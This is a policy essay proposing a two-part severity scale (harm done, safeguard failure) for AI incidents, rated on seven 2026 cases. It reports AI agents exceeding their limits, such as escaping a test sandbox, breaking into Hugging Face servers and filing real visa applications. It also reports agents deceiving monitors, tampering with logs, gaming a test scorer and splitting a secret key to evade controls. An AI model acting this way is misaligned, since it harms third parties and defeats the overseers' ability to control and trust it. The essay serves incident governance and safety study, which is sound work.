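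Reversibility matters too. Gomez and colleagues break it into four stages: containing the incident, regaining control, restoring the technology and restoring society. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, similarly rates scenarios on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. A simple scale can include reversibility without a separate score by counting reversed harm as the effort it took to undo, and permanent harm at its full size. The wiki spam then counts as the evenings a moderator lost to it, and a copied photograph counts in full because the harm is permanent.

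The harm criteria can also include spread, measured as the number of people or organisations affected. Whether an incident is still spreading works better as a temporary flag, because it affects how urgently to act but changes once somebody contains the incident.

A severity scale that added points for malice would give different ratings to the same harm. Leaked medical records hurt a patient just as much whether a faulty agent or a thief leaked them, yet the rating would have to drop if an apparent attack turned out to be an accident. The argument for including intent is that a criminal who succeeds will probably try again and adapt to new defences, while a bug stays the same until someone fixes it.

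Autonomy is harder to leave out, because many safety researchers worry about it most. Gomez and colleagues excluded it because, they argued, it cannot justify escalation by itself. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* instead grades the agent's conduct. It covers 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for overreach (how far beyond its task the agent knowingly went) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

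METR's tiers suggest a compromise, which is to rate an agent's conduct by the safeguards it defeats. Mawson describes an OpenAI agent that split a secret access key into pieces to evade security controls and published it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Splitting the key should raise the rating if it got the key past a safeguard. If a filter had caught the pieces, the attempt would still interest researchers but should not raise the rating, because the safeguard would have worked.

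The example scale therefore rates incidents by the harm done and any failure of safeguards. Separate fields beside the rating record intent and whether the AI acted without being asked, which can help in choosing a remedy.

### Write criteria that outsiders can check

Two strangers with the same evidence would usually apply a good criterion in the same way. "Significant" harm is not a good criterion because it could cover both a user who restored a folder from a backup in ten minutes and a firm that permanently lost its customer records. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) uses the word for a model that deleted people's files and entire business databases without consent.

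The top level needs a clear threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law starts its catastrophic category at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. With OpenAI's threshold, the top level would probably stay empty for years, and the lower levels would have to cover every real incident. The illustrative scale uses thresholds close to California's. An incident gets the highest level it reaches in any column.

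| Harm done | People | Money and property | Data and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 None | No known effect | No known loss | No known effect |
| 1 Minor | Annoyance or lost time | Up to $10,000 | Disruption of a small site or office |
| 2 Limited | Distress or injury that needs no treatment | Up to $1 million | Access to private data not known to be sensitive |
| 3 Serious | Someone needs treatment, or appears in a fake sexual image | Up to $100 million | Theft of sensitive personal data or of state or trade secrets; an essential service down for over 24 hours |
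| 4 Severe | A death or permanent injury, or level-3 harm to over 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion | Theft of sensitive data on over a million people; an essential service down for over a week |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 50 deaths or permanent injuries | Over $1 billion | A society cannot restore essential services without outside help |

Each row equates different kinds of harm, which is a value judgement. One death is level 4, the same as a financial loss of more than $100 million. If a death were valued at $6 million, as Wheatley and colleagues did for nuclear accidents, it would be only level 3. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that severity scales treat very different harms as comparable, and that deaths and property damage fit thresholds more easily than diffuse harms do. Publishing the table lets critics see the trade-offs and argue for others, though it doesn't remove the problem.

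Safeguard failure has four levels:

- **0:** No barrier failed.
- **1:** A barrier failed, but an independent one stopped the event or would have stopped anything worse.
- **2:** The remaining barriers were weak, or worked only after harm had begun.
- **3:** No working barrier remained, and harm at level 4 or 5 was a credible result.

An incident is rated 2 if no barrier remained but nothing worse than level 3 could credibly have happened. This cap keeps failures of trivial safeguards out of the top level.

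Two barriers are independent only if one flaw cannot defeat both. OpenAI gave its test agents a program called Artifactory so they could install approved software without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack, agents used the same program to exchange messages and break out to the internet. Someone counting barriers on a diagram of the test could easily have counted too many.

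### Choose how to combine the measures

Taking the worst score, as INES does, is simple and keeps a bad score visible, but it ignores the other score. Adding the scores uses both, but it treats ranks as quantities. It also counts some facts twice, because an incident that did severe harm usually got past the safeguards too.

A two-part label, such as "harm 2, safeguards 3", keeps both facts, but nobody can use it to rank incidents without deciding which part matters more. It is also harder to fit in a headline.

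European aviation rates each event with a letter and a digit, then converts them into a risk number. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the main aim was to separate the riskier accidents and serious incidents from the less risky ones. In EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the letter shows how severe the worst likely accident would be, from E (injuries, but none fatal or life-changing) to X (more than 100 possible deaths). The digit, from 0 to 9, shows how much protection remained, with 0 meaning that the accident happened. Each extra point of protection divides the risk number by ten.

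Suppose two airliners nearly collide and the pilots swerve at the last moment. Late recovery is a weak barrier with a weight of 1, so the event scores X1, or 100,000. An accident with minor injuries scores E0, or 1,000. The near miss therefore scores 100 times as much as the accident.

Now suppose a cockpit alarm with a weight of 3 prevented the collision earlier. If assessors assume that late recovery and a final element of protection were still available, the weights add up to 5, the event scores X3 and its number is 1,000, the same as the minor accident. If they assume those two barriers would have failed, the weight is 3 and the number is 10,000, ten times higher, even though neither barrier was needed.

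Barrier weights also involve opinion. The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Barrier Assessment* states that the weights it uses for near collisions reflect the subjective views of the people it consulted. AI developers have much less experience of how often their barriers fail, so the illustrative scale keeps the two-part label instead of converting it.

### Set rules for near misses, clusters and missing facts

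A severity scale needs a rule for rating near misses because people tend to find them reassuring. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) quotes research finding that near misses "may masquerade as success" and so breed complacency. To counter this, ICAO has assessors first ask how severe the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated.

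Aviation authorities disagree about whether luck should affect a severity rating. EASA's final barrier includes "providence", so good luck can lower a rating slightly. The Ministry of Defence's *Perceived Severity*, which guides people reporting British military safety incidents, tells them to make no allowance for luck. The British rule is better for AI. In the Moltbook case, security researchers got into the exposed database in less than three minutes. It was lucky that they were researchers, since the next people to get in could have been thieves.

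A model's own restraint is harder to judge. It should count as a barrier only if earlier tests gave good reason to rely on it. At Hugging Face, the agent issued its destructive commands to cloud services only as simulations. Developers do train models to avoid causing damage, which is a reason to count this restraint, but these models had just ignored several other limits, and nobody had shown in advance that they would stay within this one.

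Testers sometimes remove a barrier on purpose. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to measure the models' full abilities. The agents did not break out, but some went beyond their instructions, and AISI had no purpose-built monitoring of the tests as they ran. A missing barrier leaves people as exposed as a broken one, so the rating should treat them alike. The written reasons for the rating should record that testers removed the barrier deliberately, because the remedy is different.

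Incidents belong in one cluster if a single fix would have prevented all of them. This test is a rougher version of the method used by Gomez and colleagues, who group incidents by technical, capability or contextual causes, each with its own time window. The German wiki and the dozen other sites where similar agents posted probably form one cluster, because properly enforced read-only access would have stopped the posts. That fix would not have closed the flaw in Artifactory, so the Hugging Face attack belongs in a separate cluster unless investigators trace both to how OpenAI trained its models. The timing doesn't show whether they belong together. According to Willison's timeline, agents posted on the wiki from May 24 to July 2, while other agents were already using the message board inside OpenAI.

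Without such a rule, the unit of counting is arbitrary. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki takeover and the Hugging Face attack in one entry. Two other OECD entries cover only the wiki takeover, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) wrongly dates it to 2023.

When facts are missing, assessors should give a range of severity ratings. If they assumed the best, companies would gain by withholding information, and if they assumed the worst, most early ratings would be alarming and wrong. EASA has assessors mark whether they know or only assume that a safety barrier held. Assessors of AI incidents could do the same and name the missing fact that would narrow the range. The public rating would be the best estimate, but the top of the range would determine whether to investigate, so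 a company that withheld facts would face an investigation sooner.

Developers often hold the facts about an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list three kinds of evidence that investigators need: logs of what the agent did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public databases usually lack sensitive records such as the agent's written reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

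### Attach a response to each tier

A rating is useful to officials only if it changes what somebody does. The two parts of the label call for different responses, since the harm done determines what victims and the public need, and the safeguard failure determines what investigators and engineers need. The deadlines in the table are illustrative.

| Score | Response to harm done | Response to safeguard failure |
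|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Keep a record |
| 1 | Include in a quarterly summary | Fix the fault and include it in the summary |
| 2 | Notify the people affected, and the regulator within 15 days | Pause the activity until the developer can name a working barrier |
| 3 | Notify the regulator within 3 days and warn the public if people can protect themselves | Stop the activity and let outsiders investigate the cause |
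| 4 | Notify the regulator within 24 hours; government helps victims | Not used |
| 5 | Emergency response, with other countries if necessary | Not used |

The July attack shows why safeguard failure needs its own escalation trigger. OpenAI's technical report states that on June 27 a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The test had caused no known harm outside OpenAI. Under the table's rules, a safeguard score of 2 would have paused the test two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

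The outside investigation at level 3 follows a proposal from METR. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models and analysing the training data. Such investigations are expensive and intrusive, so the criteria for level 3 have to be strict.

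### Whether a harmless intrusion can matter more than harmful misuse

Many people who studied the July attack cared more about its implications than about the stolen data. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one we get. On this view, a severity scale should rank such an event above ordinary crimes.

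A simple calculation supports them. Suppose an intrusion does no damage but reveals a flaw with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 billion in damage before anyone fixes it. The expected damage is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.001 × $1,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

That is twice as much as a fraud that certainly cost $500,000. By this reckoning, the harmless intrusion matters more.

But the result depends heavily on the probability. At 1 in 2,000, the two incidents are equal. At 1 in 10,000, the expected damage is $100,000, a fifth of the fraud, and at 1 in 100 it is $10 million, 20 times the fraud. Past experience does little to narrow this range. If 30 similar intrusions had happened and none had caused a billion-dollar loss, the usual 95% upper limit on the probability would still be nearly 10%, so the expected damage could be anything from almost nothing to about $95 million.

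The comparison also underrates the fraud, because it sets the fraud's past loss against the intrusion's possible future loss. No response can prevent the $500,000 loss now, but if the same trick is likely to work three more times, the fraud has $1.5 million of expected damage ahead and ranks above the intrusion again. Misuse often recurs, and its rate is easier to measure than the chance of a first catastrophe. At the peak of the Grok episode, for example, it was easy to predict thousands more images in the next hour.

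The case for investigating is less fragile than the ranking. If an investigation costs $50,000 and would halve the chance of the billion-dollar loss, it pays for itself whenever that chance is above 1 in 10,000. A regulator can therefore see that the intrusion is worth examining without knowing whether it is worse than the fraud. The objection is right about investigations, and a separate safeguard score addresses it without implying that a harmless event did great harm.

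Some warnings come from experiments rather than incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider this even more concerning than the OpenAI attack. If the experiment stayed under control, the illustrative scale would rate it zero for both harm and safeguard failure. An incident scale covers only what happened and which barriers failed, so governments need another way to assess what models can do.

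### Rate the seven cases

The ratings below use the public facts. A range in brackets means that a missing fact could change the score.

| Case | Harm done | Safeguard failure | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | 4 | 3 | Almost certainly more than 1,000 real people depicted; X added effective limits only afterwards |
| GTG-1002 | 3 (2–4) | 2 | Spies broke into several organisations; Anthropic's monitoring worked, but late |
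| Hugging Face | 2 (2–3) | 3 | Limited data taken and servers rebuilt; nothing stopped the attack while it was happening |
| Australian Medicare portal | 2 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | Non-public files opened; the portal's blocks failed |
| German wiki | 1 | 2 | Tens of hours of cleaning; agents wrote to the site for weeks |
| US visa applications | 1 (0–2) | 1 (0–1) | Some clerical work; incomplete forms could not produce visas |
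| Intelligence report | 0 | 2 (1–3) | No military action; unclear what prevented it |

The Hugging Face harm score could rise to 3 because agents downloaded four private code repositories, which might contain trade secrets. The safeguard score is more certain. OpenAI's technical report states that agents found 14 exposed user credentials, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform, and shared the credentials with other agents. The agents could therefore plausibly have tampered with software that other people download. OpenAI noticed the attack only after it had ended. Greenblatt adds that agents tried to tamper with logs while working to fool the test's scorer.

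GTG-1002 has a wide score range because Anthropic has not said what the spies took. The score would be 2 if they took routine business files and 4 if they took secrets worth over $100 million. The Medicare scores depend on what the non-public files contain. Fischer and Presta note that most reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data, so the lower scores are more likely. The visa score would rise if the forms named real people, and its safeguard score would fall to 0 if someone had told Claude to submit them.

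The wiki incident gets a 2 for safeguards because of the cap. OpenAI's restrictions failed for weeks, but nothing on a dormant hobbyist site could have led to severe harm. Adding the other affected sites to the cluster might raise the harm score to 2 if the combined cleanup cost more than $10,000.

The next table ranks the cases by their best estimates under four rules. "Harm first" ranks by harm score and breaks ties by safeguard score, and "safeguards first" does the reverse. An equals sign marks a tie.

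| Case | Worst score | Sum | Harm first | Safeguards first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GTG-1002 | 2= | 2= | 2 | 3 |
| Hugging Face | 2= | 2= | 3 | 2 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 4= | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| German wiki | 4= | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Intelligence report | 4= | 6= | 7 | 6 |
| US visa applications | 7 | 6= | 6 | 7 |

The Grok images rank first under every rule, even though they involved no hacking and no escaped agent. Only GTG-1002 could tie with them, and only under the worst-score rule with scores at the extremes of their ranges.

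Both single-number rules give GTG-1002 and Hugging Face the same score, which repeats the original problem of lumping different incidents together. The two-part label separates them by rating GTG-1002 "harm 3, safeguards 2" and Hugging Face "harm 2, safeguards 3". The worst-score rule also gives spam on a wiki the same score as a report that nearly led to a military attack.

The intelligence report's rank is the least stable. If only chance prevented military action, its safeguard score is 3, and it ties with Hugging Face and GTG-1002 for second under the worst-score rule. If a reviewer caught the error as intended, its safeguard score is 1, and it ties for last. Finding out what prevented the attack would therefore improve the ranking more than refining the formula would.

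### Signs of a bad scale

A scale is probably too coarse if most incidents fall into one tier even though people would want to handle them differently. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Harmonics* that a two-level scale could miss the difference between a life-threatening misdiagnosis and slight bias in an advertisement. The seven cases cover five of the six harm levels, but they are a poor test because they were so different to begin with. A fairer test would rate 100 incidents drawn at random from a database. Most incidents may really be minor, so designers should look at what is in a crowded bottom tier before splitting it.

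Disagreement between raters is another warning sign. Vei and colleagues cite a finding that editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident's severity differently because they lack information. The percentage of ratings that match can hide this problem because some matches happen by chance. Suppose two raters each put 78% of incidents in the lowest level and agree 80% of the time on whether an incident belongs there. They would agree about 66% of the time by chance (0.78² + 0.22²). Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for chance, is (0.80 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66), or about 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who disagree because facts are missing need better evidence, but if they disagree despite having the same facts, the criteria need rewriting.

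Severity ratings should not depend on publicity. On September 4, 2026, an OECD entry described the German wiki as a virtual community. Two days later, after many news stories, another entry called it a critical online infrastructure. The site had not become more important. Publicity may explain the new description, but AI software writes these entries, so the change may also be random. Designers can test whether publicity affects ratings by giving one group of raters the bare facts and another group the same facts with company names and headlines. If the second group gives higher ratings, the ratings partly reflect publicity.

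A change in the rating method can also look like a change in the incidents themselves. The UK Airprox Board warns that its assessments from different years are not directly comparable, because it has revised its system. Anyone who revises an AI severity scale should re-rate a sample of old incidents under the new criteria before announcing a trend. They should also check whether incidents cluster just below any level that triggers a report. If the trigger is a $1 million loss, and companies value far more losses at $990,000 than at $1,010,000, they are probably adjusting their estimates to avoid reporting.

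## Who should assign the tier, and how to tell the public

If OpenAI had rated the severity of the Hugging Face breach on July 20, the day it learned that its own agents were responsible, it would have had the best evidence of anyone but also the most to lose from a high rating. An outside rater with no stake in the result would have had very little evidence.

### Four possible raters

| Rater | Access to evidence | Speed | Incentives | Public trust |
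|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, the model's written reasoning and the staff who ran it, but often little information about victims | Hours or days | To rate low, or not to report at all | Probably low |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Weeks or months | To avoid blame, which can push a rating up or down | Likely to vary with politics |
| Independent investigator | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Weeks | To be accurate, but also to be invited back | Probably the highest, if the terms are public |
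| Open database | News reports and public submissions | Days after the news breaks | To be complete | Independent of companies, but short of facts |

The column on trust is mostly guesswork. Nearly three in four Americans think technology firms do too little to prevent harm, so many would presumably doubt a company that rated its own incident "minor", but the pollsters did not ask about that.

A regulator can demand documents, but a company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States and finds that few reporting systems succeed both in teaching lessons and in punishing the people responsible. Regulators may also prefer not to hear about incidents that make them look bad. The intelligence report that nearly led to military action would be especially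 awkward for a federal regulator to rate, because the near miss was the government's own.

American aviation gets around this by separating regulation from incident reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, has the space agency NASA run its voluntary reporting system. NASA cannot punish an airline, and it can promise anonymity and some protection from liability. Copying this for AI would be harder because there are so few large developers. If an anonymous report said that a developer's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test, people would quickly work out which developer it was.

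Open databases are the easiest option because they already exist. But they lack industry support and often don't have the information needed to learn from an incident. Eight of the nine industries also have some other reporting system. A database editor could have rated the spam on the German wiki fairly well from the public edits, but could not have known how many barriers stood between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face's servers.

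### Why developers see most and report least

OpenAI's security tool detected agents scanning its research network on June 27, when nobody outside the company could have known about it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of automated checks that developers use. Fast filters screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically review the logs. Good practice includes separating real incidents from false alarms and giving each a severity level, so that it reaches the right team. A developer that does this has a severity rating before anyone else hears of the incident.

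Developers still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3%. Many of those were probably ordinary technical faults, but developers also miss incidents caused by agents. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in four days before OpenAI learned whose agents had done it. A developer can see what its system did, but a harm score depends mostly on evidence of the damage, which the victim has.

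Reporting an incident also helps others more than it helps the developer. Other companies can use the report to fix the same weakness, and the public learns about a danger, but the developer faces questions and press coverage when it could have fixed its own systems without telling anyone. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that a candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish.

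Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and propose making reports cheaper to file. That would help small firms more than OpenAI, which can afford the paperwork and has more reason to worry about what the report reveals.

Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. They did very little harm, yet they prompted the first "action" by a new White House task force on AI, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). A published low rating might have helped Anthropic, because it would have given officials and reporters a reason to treat the event as minor.

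### METR's investigation as a model of outside review

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much outsiders can learn with a developer's help. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, 2026. Greenblatt reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

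OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board and supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A company investigating itself could run the same check, but it would have less reason to look for gaps.

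The investigators were much more independent than the terms they worked under. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the scope and terms. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

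In a footnote to the report, the investigators acknowledge that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but anyone who needs a developer's invitation to the next investigation will feel the same pressure, however honest they are.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attacking agents had run on. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look innocent. The agent that analysed this did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to check the analysis, thought the first might have made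 the behaviour sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that either was lying, but they could not rule it out. Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods reward models for misleading investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to prevent this.

The investigation would have been more useful for scoring the failure of safeguards than for scoring harm, the other half of a severity rating. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. None covered how much harm the attack did, so the harm score would still depend on what OpenAI and Hugging Face have said.

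A better model for the worst incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. It has no power to regulate, is insulated from politics and lets outside experts and the companies involved take part. An AI equivalent would need a legal right to the evidence, including evidence held by the victim, and would have to set its own scope. Ten investigations a year, at $400,000 each, would cost $4 million in computing alone, so most incidents would have to be handled more cheaply.

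### What the US government has asked for

President Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It soon told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm quickly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

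Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by October 15. Hoefer adds that at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents, and covers preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting.

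The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an adversary directed the actions. By this definition, the German wiki, Hugging Face and Medicare cases are probably control incidents, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. GTG-1002's spying and the Grok images are not, because people asked for them. The guidance separates misuse from unintended model actions more clearly than most of the laws do.

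The guidance is less helpful about near misses. It defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and the definition doesn't mention harm. When OpenAI's agents used Artifactory to exchange messages in June, they had already got around a restriction, so that would probably count as an incident under the guidance. Under the OECD's definitions, it was only a hazard until it harmed somebody. Anyone comparing American totals with the OECD's will have to allow for this difference.

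Neither effort has produced a common severity scale. The guidance says that control incidents range in severity and that each organisation should set its own scoring, but it leaves "Incident Severity Scores" to future work. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure, as Hoefer summarises it, has no severity threshold, though the process Michael is designing could still include one. For now, two companies could rate the same incident as level 3 and level 1. Sidhu and colleagues say that the lack of a standard classification across the field makes it hard to compare how companies sort their incidents.

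The government has a scheme for scoring ordinary cyberattacks. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, it gives each incident a weighted average from 0 to 100 and then a priority, from "baseline" up to "emergency". The scheme also considers whether incidents are connected, which would be useful for clusters of AI incidents. But an average can hide a very high score in one category. If ten categories had equal weight, an attack that scored 100 on one and 0 on the other nine would score 10 overall.

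In May, NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants that covered misuse and attacks on AI systems as well as agents that exceed their instructions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work on sharing information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A shared severity scale would fit into that work.

### Dividing the job

No single rater is good at everything, so it seems best to split the work by stage:

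1. The developer publishes a provisional rating within three days of noticing an incident.
2. A public body that cannot fine the developer confirms or changes the rating.
3. Independent investigators examine any incident whose safeguard score might be 3.
4. Open databases copy each rating and record any disagreement with it.

In the United States, NIST is the obvious candidate for the second job, because it writes standards and does not punish companies. The White House task force is a poor candidate. The FTC can take companies to court, and the Justice Department has its own group to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes as the department's main link to the White House task force. Prosecutors should be able to pursue a reckless company, but companies will write more useful reports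 if those reports are not addressed to prosecutors.

A weakness of this arrangement is that a body without power over companies cannot make them hand over evidence. A regulator would have to compel them, and the law would have to say when the regulator could also use that evidence to impose a penalty. Companies will push for a lenient rule, and legislators should be wary of one that lets a firm escape a fine simply by reporting first.

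Private auditors could do some of the checking. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a nonbinding White House accord that calls for four layers of controls and audits. According to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), company leaders and the task force's chairs agreed on December 3 to deadlines for four of its main goals, and external safety auditors are due to be hired by the end of that month. An auditor may get better access than METR did, but one that a developer pays and can replace has an obvious reason to be lenient. Matias and Zhang want strong standards for documenting and reducing conflicts of interest, which would matter most here.

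### How to publish a provisional rating

If only independent investigators could rate an incident, the public would have waited until August 26 for a rating of the Hugging Face breach, nearly six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed it. A provisional rating fills that gap, provided readers can see that it is provisional. Each notice should contain:

- the two-part score, with a range wherever a missing fact could change it
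- the reasons for the score, in words a newspaper could print
- what the rater does not know, and who has that information
- the dates on which the incident began, the developer noticed it and the developer reported it
- the date of the next review
- every earlier rating, with the reason it changed

The three dates are there because a delay can have different causes. Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer. Most of the delay was in noticing, so better monitoring would have helped the police much more than a strict reporting deadline.

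The visa case shows how a revision might work. On the illustrative scale, it scored 1 for harm and 1 for safeguards. Both scores had ranges, partly because it was unclear whether somebody had told Claude to submit real forms. Hoefer explains that Claude was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When that failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications.

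| Rating | Harm done | Safeguard failure | Reason | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 (0–2) | 1 (0–1) | Claude filed 20 incomplete applications, which could not produce visas | Whether anyone told Claude to use the real site; whether the forms named real people |
| Revised | 1 (0–2) | 1 | Claude left the practice form without being asked; the department processed none of the applications | Whether the forms named real people |

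The headline score is the same, but the revised entry rules out the most innocent explanation and shows which question to ask next. A database that overwrote the first row would lose this information.

Details that could help another intruder, such as exactly how an agent got into a server, should stay out of a notice until the owner has fixed the flaw. The score and a plain description of the harm rarely carry that risk, so a company should have to persuade the outside body before withholding them on security grounds.

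### How it can go wrong

**Companies may rate their own incidents too low.** A single low rating doesn't prove bias, because early facts are often wrong, but a pattern of upward corrections is harder to explain as honest error. If a developer rates its incidents honestly, the outside body should raise its ratings about as often as it lowers them. If the body changed ten of a company's ratings, the chance that honest errors would lead it to raise nine or more is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Anyone could do this calculation if the body published every revision. However, it would take years to gather ten corrections for a small company, and a clever company could evade the test by underrating only the incidents whose ratings mattered most.

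The outside body will come under pressure too. Officials may rate incidents too low to protect an important national company, or rate everything high so that nobody can blame them later. Naming the person or panel responsible for each rating, and publishing any dissent, would make both problems easier to spot.

**A rating may rise too late**, as Japan's did after Fukushima. Review dates help because somebody has to publish an entry even when nothing has changed, and even "no change, still waiting for OpenAI's logs" is useful to readers. The rater should also raise a score as soon as the evidence supports it, without waiting for a complete account. METR's investigators had only about a fifth of their eventual transcripts for their first two visits. That was probably enough to show that OpenAI's safeguards had failed badly, but not to explain why.

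**People may read a low rating as "nothing happened".** This is the hardest of the three to prevent, because a low harm score does mean that little happened to anybody. The German wiki scored 1 for harm and 2 for safeguards, and a hurried headline writer will use only the harm score. The intelligence report scored 0 for harm, which may lead people to stop reading.

Plain wording should help more than another number. The notice for the wiki incident could begin, "A volunteer spent weeks removing spam. The limits on OpenAI's agents failed, and investigators are finding out why." That wouldn't give the public a reason to panic or OpenAI an excuse to treat the matter as settled. Companies will still quote the first sentence and campaigners the second, but anyone who looks up either quote will find both in the same notice.

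### Testing whether tiers change what people think

All of this assumes that readers would use a severity rating if they had one. Hsee's experiment with test scores is encouraging, because students told the scores apart much better once they knew the range. But they were judging imaginary applicants, about whom they had no strong feelings. People who already distrust AI companies, or who find the whole subject silly, may ignore a tier that contradicts their view. The experiment also measured ratings rather than views about policy, so it cannot show whether a tier would change what people want the government to do.

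A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups. Each group would read about either a mild incident, such as the wiki, or a grave one, such as the GTG-1002 spying, with or without its tier. Each person should read about only one incident, because someone who reads about both can compare them without the scale. Everyone would then rate the incident's severity from 0 to 10 and say whether the government should do nothing, investigate, fine the company or halt the technology. If the scale works, the tier should lower ratings of the wiki, raise ratings of the spying, or both.

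Researchers measure such shifts in standard deviations, a standard deviation being the typical spread of people's answers. A shift of 0.2 is usually considered small. To have an 80% chance of detecting one at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people

so 400 per group, or 1,600 in all, would be enough to test each incident separately. The more important result is whether the two incidents move apart. That comparison involves four averages instead of two, so it is noisier. Detecting a change of 0.2 in the gap would take nearly 800 people per group. If the tier lowered the wiki's rating by 0.2 and raised the spying's by 0.2, however, the gap would grow by 0.4, and about 200 per group would do.

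Three additions would make the test more useful. One group could see the tier with a past example at every level, to test whether people understand the number without the examples. Another could see the wrong tier, with an explanation afterwards. If people rated the wiki as grave just because it was labelled that way, the scale would have a strong influence on opinion, and a careless rater could mislead the public. The researchers could also attribute the same rating to OpenAI, a regulator or an independent panel, which would provide some evidence about whom the public trusts, where there are now only guesses.
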